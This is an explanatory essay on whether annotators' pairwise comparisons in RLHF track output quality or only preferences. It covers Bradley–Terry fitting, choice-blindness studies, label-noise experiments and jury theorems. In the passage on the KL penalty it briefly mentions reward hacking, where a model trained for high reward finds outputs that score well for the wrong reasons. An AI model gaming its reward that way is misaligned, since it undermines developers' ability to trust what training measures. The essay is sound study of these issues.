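# Do Human Rankings of AI Outputs Track Quality or Only Preferences?

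## What a pairwise comparison is and how it becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers show a person two outputs to the same prompt and ask which is better. They collect thousands of these pairwise comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and use the second model's scores to adjust the first. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values. Developers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models, by counting how often people choose one model's outputs over another's. The people who make the comparisons, usually contractors or crowdworkers, are called annotators.

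When an annotator picks one of two texts, the choice could be an imperfect measurement of which text is better, or it could just record which one that person liked. The system works under either interpretation, and Coyne finds that its designers rarely state what role they intend the judgements to play.

### The question put to the annotator

In a test set from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. In one reply, the assistant apologizes for not knowing the answer and suggests Google. The other reply reports the results of a Google search and describes the Electoral College, the body that formally picks the president. This second reply reads well but contains several errors. It gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number a candidate needs as 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270.

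The researchers marked the apology as the better reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that models they had trained on crowdworkers' choices strongly favoured the other one. This was the largest error on a test where their model agreed with the researchers 86% of the time, and a human-written reply of this kind was probably unlike anything in the training data. The pair is therefore a poor guide to how often such models go wrong, but it illustrates how many different things a comparison can be about.

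Suppose an annotator doesn't know how many electors there are and picks the fluent reply. Her choice is a mistake if the question was "Which is better?" and better includes accurate, but not if the question was "Which do you prefer?" If the question was "Which best fits company policy?", one of Coyne's examples, the answer depends on the policy. Anthropic's instructions told crowdworkers that the assistant cannot look things up and should get no reward for claiming that it can. The fluent reply opens with such a claim, so under that rule it loses whether or not its number of electors is right.

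Coyne connects such wordings to three roles an annotator might have (extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of a population) and notes that some wordings are vague enough to fit all three. Real instructions tend to blend the roles. Bai and colleagues asked for the "more helpful and honest" response, treated that as equivalent to the better one, and largely left crowdworkers to decide what the words meant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gave much more detailed instructions. Those for the final evaluations define helpful, truthful and harmless, and give rules for trading one against another. In borderline cases, where the rules don't settle the choice, the annotator is guided by her own preference, by asking which output she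 would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues also changed the annotators' priorities during that project. They asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same output could therefore be ranked above another in the training data and below it in the evaluation, even if no one's taste had changed.

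A second dataset that Bai and colleagues collected shows how much the question matters. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* of two responses. Models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse also held. Worse than chance means that outputs that did well by one standard tended to do badly by the other.

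### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. Their procedure had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each one yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these: a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number.
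3. They trained the imitating model further, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, since annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that an annotator chooses $A$ is

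$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. As $A$'s lead grows, the chance climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose output $w$ and rejected output $l$, the penalty, or loss, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

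and the researchers minimise its average over all comparisons.

Suppose annotators compare $A$ and $B$ a hundred times and choose $A$ in 75 of them. Write $d$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$ and $\sigma(d)$ for $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The average loss is

$$-0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. That requires $e^{-d} = 1/3$, so $d = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. In general the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, and odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1. Bai and colleagues also convert these gaps to the Elo scale familiar from chess, at about 174 Elo points to one point of reward, which makes a 75% win rate worth roughly 191 Elo points. Few real pairs get a hundred judgements. The reward model estimates the gap for a new pair from whatever it has learned on other pairs.

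The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted choice. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by convention, shifting the scores until the contractors' own replies averaged zero. Annotators also compare outputs only within a prompt, so their choices don't determine whether an output that scores 2 on one prompt is better than an output that scores 1 on another.

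The size of a gap reflects how often people chose one output, not how much better they thought it was. A slight preference that everybody shares produces a larger gap than a strong one that 60% of people share. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark the strength of a preference, but then dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

In the third step the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the quantity

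$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the model before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues include it because a language model trained for high reward will otherwise find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. One version of their objective has a further term to preserve the model's ability at ordinary text prediction. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. Coyne also applies almost all of his analysis to these methods, since they learn from the same human judgements.

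### One formula with two histories

The idea of recovering a scale from comparisons is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples or children's drawings. The same person, shown the same pair twice, may give different answers. Thurstone inferred that each object produces an inner response that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever object has the higher response at that moment. The frequency of each answer then reveals how far apart the two objects typically lie. In the simplest version, where all responses fluctuate equally and independently,

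$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\; x_{12}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, in units of the fluctuation, and $x_{12}$ is the point on a normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion. A 75% win rate gives a gap of about 0.95.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of pairwise data in RLHF back to it. Bradley and Terry gave each object a positive number and set its chance of beating another object to its own number divided by the sum of the two. Rewriting this rule in terms of the numbers' logarithms gives the logistic formula above. In practice, its predictions are hard to distinguish from those of Thurstone's version. If $A$ beats $B$ 75% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 75% of the time, Bradley and Terry's version predicts that $A$ beats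 $C$ 90% of the time, compared with 91% for Thurstone's.

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a theory of choice. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive value and that people choose options in proportion to those values. The logarithm of the value then looks like a utility, a number for how much the chooser wants the thing. Machine-learning papers often write the formula this way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from an unknown utility function and give the chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ as

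$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{u(a)}$ turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with $u$ in place of $r$.

Thurstone's work, in the older, measuring tradition, does not settle whether scores track quality. He first required the experimenter to specify what the observer is to judge, whether weight, greyness or excellence, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. With weights, an experimenter can check the resulting scale against a balance. Handwriting has no comparable check, and Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that there can be no objective criterion for the correctness of each judgement. The proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". In *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the law still allows checks of internal consistency, such as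 whether the gap from $A$ to $C$ equals the gaps from $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ added together. Data that pass such a check fit on a single scale, but the check does not establish what that scale measures.

The utility tradition settles no more than this. Three quite different situations would all give the 75% in the worked example:

- Every annotator is trying to pick the more accurate output, and each has a 75% chance of getting it right.
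- Three quarters of the annotators firmly like $A$ and one quarter firmly like $B$, and nobody is wrong about anything.
- Everyone's taste wavers, and on a given day each person has a 75% chance of leaning towards $A$.

The fitted gap is 1.10 in each case. Thurstone saw part of this problem. His law described a single observer judging repeatedly, and he wrote that applying it to a group required an extra assumption, safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

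Accurate predictions don't help separate the three cases either. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model's scores very closely matched the rate at which crowdworkers chose one response over another. This is solid evidence that the reward model had learned what crowdworkers choose, at least for outputs like those in its training data, but it doesn't show why they choose it.

### Two readings of the score

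On the *quality reading*, a comparison is a fallible measurement of which output is better by a standard independent of what the annotator likes. Annotators can be wrong by that standard, and combining their answers helps cancel out their errors. On the *preference reading*, a comparison records what the annotator wants or likes, and combining comparisons combines preferences, much as an election does.

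The literature does not consistently distinguish quality from preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reward model predicts the log odds that a summary is "the better one, as judged by our labelers", which could mean either. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators choose which output is better, and the model trained on their choices predicts "human preferences". Ouyang and colleagues are clearer. They write that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

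Agreement between raters means different things depending on whether comparisons measure quality or preferences. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. They called this poor. That is right if comparisons measure quality, because at least one group must often be picking the worse output. If comparisons measure preferences, the result shows that researchers and crowdworkers like different things. This isn't a flaw in the data, but it raises the question of whose preferences the model should follow.

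The two readings reflect an older philosophical dispute about value. Realists hold that some things are better than others whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and anti-realists deny that there are any such attitude-independent facts about what is better. Realism fits naturally with the quality reading and anti-realism with the preference reading, but neither view requires the matching reading. An anti-realist can agree that an annotator misapplied a written policy or miscounted the electors, since the policy and the count don't depend on what that annotator likes. A realist can believe there are facts about which output is better and still think that annotators' clicks mostly record something else.

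Human rankings therefore track quality only if there is a fact about which output is better, annotators detect it, and aggregating their judgments preserves what they detect.

The election pair certainly has a more accurate reply. It is less clear whether accuracy makes the apology better overall, since someone could reasonably find a rough outline with wrong numbers more useful than no outline. Whether annotators notice the difference in accuracy depends on what they know and how hard they look. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A dead link takes seconds to discover, so even a fact that is easy to check may not affect the comparisons.

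Aggregation can fail even when every annotator judges well. Suppose half of them judge accuracy perfectly and the other half judge friendliness perfectly. The reward model fits one score to all the comparisons without data on who made which, and that score need not be a good measure of either quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, it ranks outputs by their average win rate, known as the Borda score. If rankings reflect only preferences, there may be no fact for annotators to detect, but aggregation still raises the question of whether one score can fairly represent what many people want.

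## How a single annotator arrives at a choice

An annotator's choice can be evidence of quality or of her preferences only if it reflects something that lasts beyond the moment she chooses. If she would pick the other output tomorrow without having learned anything new, her choice is a poor measure of quality, and it is hard to call it a preference.

### Asking the same person twice

Showing an annotator the same pair again tests whether their choice is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI responses, chose the one they would rather receive, and marked it as slightly or much better. Ten returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

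Very different annotators could produce that 68%. Suppose one annotator leans towards one output in every pair, and picks it 80% of the time. Her chance of giving the same answer twice is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Another annotator has firm views on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest, which gives $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. The first has a weak preference about everything, while the second has no preference about most things. A third showing wouldn't separate them, because both would give three identical answers 52% of the time. (These sums leave out the option of answering "about the same", which the study also allowed.)

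Annotators are more consistent on some other questions about the same kind of text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. That is a lenient test, since one point on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie. Different annotators still agreed only modestly about overall similarity, so people can rate consistently and still disagree with each other.

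*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by giving them the same item twice and tying their pay to how often the two answers match. This doesn't require an expert to supply correct answers, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. An annotator who always picked the longer output would get a perfect score.

### Swapping the choice

Psychologists have also tested how firmly people hold their choices. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained why while holding the picture. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and some praised features that only the swapped-in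 face had.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each judged 20 pairs from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four.

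One participant chose a response that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page showed the one they had rejected, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

Wu then used language models to trace each justification to one of the two responses, without telling the models which swaps participants had noticed, and checked the results by hand.

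| What the justification did | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Was too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 of the 182 missed swaps, annotators gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though that response was no longer on the screen. Someone who had picked at random would have no particular reason to describe it, so the experiment doesn't show that annotators choose at random. The clearest cases of invented reasons, the 42 justifications that matched the swapped-in text, make up less than a quarter of the misses.

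People may also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured the pupils of people who had chosen between photographs or faces. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported anything. The researchers concluded that people detect many swaps but hesitate to mention them. Similarly, nine of Wu's participants raised no objection during the task but described the manipulation afterwards.

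Wu replies that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference in practice, because annotation platforms record labels, not pupil responses. But the platform records the first click, and in ordinary annotation nobody replaces it, so a missed swap would leave the label unchanged. The 91% measures what people remember and are willing to say after choosing, not the labels' error rate. An annotator who clicked differently on another day would damage the training data, but Wu leaves that test for future work.

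The study is also small and has a single author. All 18 detections came from 11 people, but the confidence interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. The justification page showed only one response, whereas professional platforms often keep both visible.

What happens after a swap is better evidence of instability. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments have come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Believing they had chosen it seems to have changed how much they liked it.

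Wu also compared participants' original choices with the labels already in the dataset. The two matched 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. This could reflect unstable choices or stable disagreement between people.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that many annotations record no genuine preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers barely correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically,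 and a forced choice between two outputs has no such option.

In other cases people care about the subject but work out their answer on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. He and Sarah Lichtenstein produced some of the best-known evidence for it in 1971, when they demonstrated preference reversals with gambles. People would choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, then put a higher price on the gamble they had just turned down. If they were consulting one stored ranking, their choices and prices should have agreed. An annotator might likewise choose one output over another, then give the rejected one a higher score out of 100, without misreading either.

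Thurstone's model treats variation in a person's answers as fluctuation around a fixed point on a scale. Constructed preferences are harder to accommodate because a change in the question can move the point itself. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some of this variation is harmless. They regard choosing $A$ in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They object to treating answers the same way when the annotator has no preference or when the answers shift with wording or screen position.

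They sort annotations into four types:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the annotator assembles an answer from whatever seems relevant at that moment.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects what the annotator values, though her view may still be unsettled.

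Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by checking whether an annotator answers consistently when the same item comes back later, when its wording or the order changes, and across different items that concern the same value. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive.

They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They attribute one person's scores of 87 and 54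 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model to a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

The ratings do conflict, but the explanations for the conflicts are less certain. The researchers assigned the types partly by asking what kind of content it was and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, largely because of this method. If the person who rated the greeting saw it beside different alternatives each time, her standard of comparison could also have changed. The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common each type is, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency. The overall rate of conflict is also unclear. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items (20%) have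 conflicting scores, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of about 44,000 pairs do.

To test whether wording affects ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They chose three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair but 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

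Both datasets contain scores for single items, whereas most RLHF annotators choose between two outputs. Choosing may be easier, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one output is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgements about harm, politics and other contested values.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

A developer might respond by dropping annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

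$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance across random prompts she rated}}$$

They report that removing annotators with high scores flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

This measure is very different from asking the same question twice, because the prompts within a theme vary. Suppose that, within the theme of privacy, an annotator gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 90 to a request for its pupils' personal details. The distinction is sensible, but it gives her a higher inconsistency score than an annotator who gives 90 to both.

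The reported effects also need careful reading. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Because removing the *consistent* annotators also changes verdicts, a flip alone doesn't show that the data have improved.

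Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators also makes the verdicts stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter mostly removes more permissive annotators rather than an identifiable social group. That could be an improvement if the stricter annotators are more accurate, but their consistency doesn't show that they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

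### What the annotator believes about the model

People who want the same thing can also give different answers because they expect the AI to behave differently. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. The paper therefore proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the score of a stretch of driving depends on how the annotator expects the car to behave afterwards.

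An experiment tested this idea by having people compare videos of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched a car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the answers that participants were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no introductory video.

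All three groups may have valued speed and safety equally. A developer who treated the difference as noise or a conflict of values would misread it. The same could happen with chatbots if annotators disagree about whether the assistant can look things up.

Annotators' false beliefs can make a trained model worse. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, an error of size $\delta$ in an annotator's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. They also tested an agent in a simulated grid with cliffs. When 50% of its moves were random, the agent earned a higher average return with labels based on that rate (−7.36) than with labels based on perfect control (−8.45). When only 10% were random, however, labels based on perfect control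 worked best.

### How much instability a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested how corrupted labels affect training. Wu randomly flipped up to half of the labels in the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu tracked two measures on separate test comparisons. Pairwise accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the output the annotator chose. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs.

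Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. If annotators choose $A$ at a rate $q$ and a fraction $s$ of the labels flip, the data show $A$ winning at the rate

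$$q' = q(1-s) + (1-q)s$$

If $A$ wins 75% of the time against another output, the fitted gap between their scores is 1.10. With 30% of labels flipped, $A$ wins 60% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.41. $A$ still has the higher score, so accuracy on this pair is unaffected. In theory, the gap halves when 23% of labels are flipped, and $A$ stays ahead until 50% are flipped. A well-fitted reward model should therefore show a smaller margin when choices become less predictable.

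With limited data, though, flipping labels changes some orderings. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the smaller model ordered 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu instead flipped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, it ordered 40% differently, almost as bad as flipping half of all labels at random. Real annotators probably waver most over close pairs, as the repeated judgements after three days suggest. But Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, and an annotator choosing at random would reverse only about half of them.

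These corruptions add to whatever errors the dataset already contained. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers that 10% to 15% of the original labels were noise. The figure could be higher, because if both groups were trying to identify the better output and erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time.

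Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected from labels that carry no information. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so the picks would have seemed to improve steadily to a developer who watched only those scores.

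### What instability costs each reading

Annotators' choices can vary a good deal at random and still track quality. Random variation makes each judgement less informative, so a developer needs more of them, but it doesn't favour either output. Choices that depend on wording or screen position are a bigger problem. If everyone sees the same misleading presentation, collecting more judgements only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and showing people the same screen again won't reveal the error.

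Instability is a bigger problem for the view that rankings track preferences. If an annotator prefers $A$ when she chooses between answers and $B$ when she scores them, she may have no underlying preference for either method to get wrong. A developer could favour the answer the annotator would give after reflection, or with full information, but would need a reason to pick those conditions, and her choices and scores don't provide one.

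Non-attitudes cause trouble even when they are purely random. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators choose $A$. Perhaps 80 prefer $A$ and 20 prefer $B$, or perhaps 60 prefer $A$ and the other 40 have no preference and split evenly. The reward model learns a gap of 1.39 either way. The difference matters if the aim is to combine preferences, because the majority overrules 20 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

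## When a majority of annotators is evidence of the truth

If annotators are trying to detect which output is better, their random errors should cancel out when enough of them judge the same pair. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which gives conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two alternatives. His theorem has three premises:

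1. One of the alternatives is correct, whatever the voters think.
2. Every voter has the same chance $p$ of choosing it, and $p$ is above one half. This chance is the voter's competence.
3. Voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is.

If all three hold, the majority's chance of being right grows with the number of voters and approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters $n$, that chance is

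$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. Suppose competence is 0.6. With three voters, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters it is right 75% of the time, and with 101 voters 98%. If competence is below one half, adding voters has the opposite effect. At 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time.

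The same reasoning works backwards, from a vote to the truth. The economist Peyton Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers 100 people who are each right 60% of the time and who vote 55 to 45 for $a$ over $b$. This result is about 58 times as likely if $a$ is correct as it is if $b$ is. In general the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

where $m$ is the winning margin in votes. Statisticians call the answer that makes the observed data most probable the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under Condorcet's premises, it is always the alternative with the most votes.

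The strength of the evidence depends on how often we assume each annotator is right. If 1,000 people split 550 to 450 and each is right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about $4 \times 10^{17}$, so the majority seems almost certain to be right. But at 60% accuracy, the correct alternative should have received about 600 votes, and 550 is more than three standard deviations below that. The vote is therefore stronger evidence that the 60% assumption is wrong than that the majority is right.

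Under Condorcet's model, if the output that wins more often really is better, the Bradley–Terry gap between two outputs' reward model scores is the log odds that a single annotator judges the pair correctly. A large gap then means that the difference in quality is easy to see, but the difference could still be small.

None of this shows that a correct answer exists. Suppose 60% of a large population prefer tea to coffee, purely as a matter of taste. By the same formula, a random sample of 101 people will contain a majority for tea 98% of the time. That majority matches the population's preference, but nobody in the sample has detected a fact about which drink is better. When a developer adds annotators and the majority's verdict stabilizes, the annotators could be detecting a correct answer or only expressing a common preference.

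The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes reliance on facts about which answer is correct as the theorems' central philosophical commitment. The theorems don't require realism about value. A socially constructed standard is enough, provided it existed before the vote and doesn't depend on who votes or how votes are counted. A written annotation policy could meet that condition. If "better" just means whatever most annotators choose, the majority is right by definition and there is no independent fact for it to estimate.

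### A misleading cue that everyone sees

Annotators usually work alone, but their errors may not be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* (2020) that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake if the same things influence them, such as a misleading witness or an overheated courtroom. Two annotators who compare the replies about the US election read the same fluent paragraph with the same wrong numbers, so if one of them believes it, the other probably will too.

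Suppose annotators are right 65% of the time on four fifths of pairs. On the remaining fifth, something makes the better output look worse, and they are right only 40% of the time. Their average competence is still $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.60$, and on any given pair they judge independently. The majority nevertheless does much worse than Condorcet's formula predicts for a competence of 0.60:

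| Annotators per pair | Majority accuracy, competence 0.60 on every pair | Majority accuracy, competence 0.65 on 80% of pairs and 0.40 on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 80.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

A very large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%, the share of ordinary pairs. Accuracy peaks at about 80.5% with 67 annotators and then falls slightly, because larger groups are less likely to get a misleading pair right by luck. Many datasets have only one to three annotators per pair, and at that size the two columns are almost indistinguishable.

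Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the problem to a tension between independence and competence. Across all pairs, annotators may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because some pairs mislead everybody. For a single pair with fixed texts and instructions, most of that correlation disappears because the shared influences no longer vary. But that pair could be one of the misleading ones, so it is unsafe to assume that annotators are more likely than not to judge it correctly. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on CCTV, a case that nearly all jurors will get wrong even if they are reliable in general. Condorcet's theorem requires independence and competence to hold over the same set of cases, and in realistic problems they rarely do.

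Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) had already proved a theorem with a weaker premise, which they call a tendency to competence. Some cases may mislead voters, but for every $\epsilon$ above zero, a competence of $0.5 + \epsilon$ must be at least as common as one of $0.5 - \epsilon$. Larger groups are then more reliable, but not infallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which competence is above 0.5, plus half the share in which it is exactly 0.5. The example in the table violates this premise because competence is 0.40 on a fifth of pairs and never 0.60, which is why accuracy could fall as the crowd grew. If competence on the misleading pairs were 0.35, accuracy would climb steadily to 80%.

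A fairly weak shared influence is enough to remove Condorcet's guarantee. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model from 1989 in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. The majority of a very large group is certain to be right only if that probability is below $1 - 1/(2p)$, which is one in six when competence $p$ is 0.6. If annotators with this competence check facts on the same website and follow it a fifth of the time, each is right only $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of the time when the website is wrong. The majority of a large enough crowd will then repeat the website's mistake.

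Dietrich and Spiekermann themselves point out that people who are systematically wrong can learn to reverse their judgements. This is a fair argument against annotators being worse than chance on all pairs. But if only a fifth of pairs are misleading, annotators would have to know which ones they are to reverse the right judgements.

Crowds do better when each member brings new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on a patient, though something about the patient's body could still make all the tests fail together. A hundred annotators who read the same two replies are all interpreting the same evidence. If the replies contain no clue about whether a claim is true, the hundredth reader can't judge it any better than the first. Asking each annotator to look for a separate source would add information that hiring more readers wouldn't.

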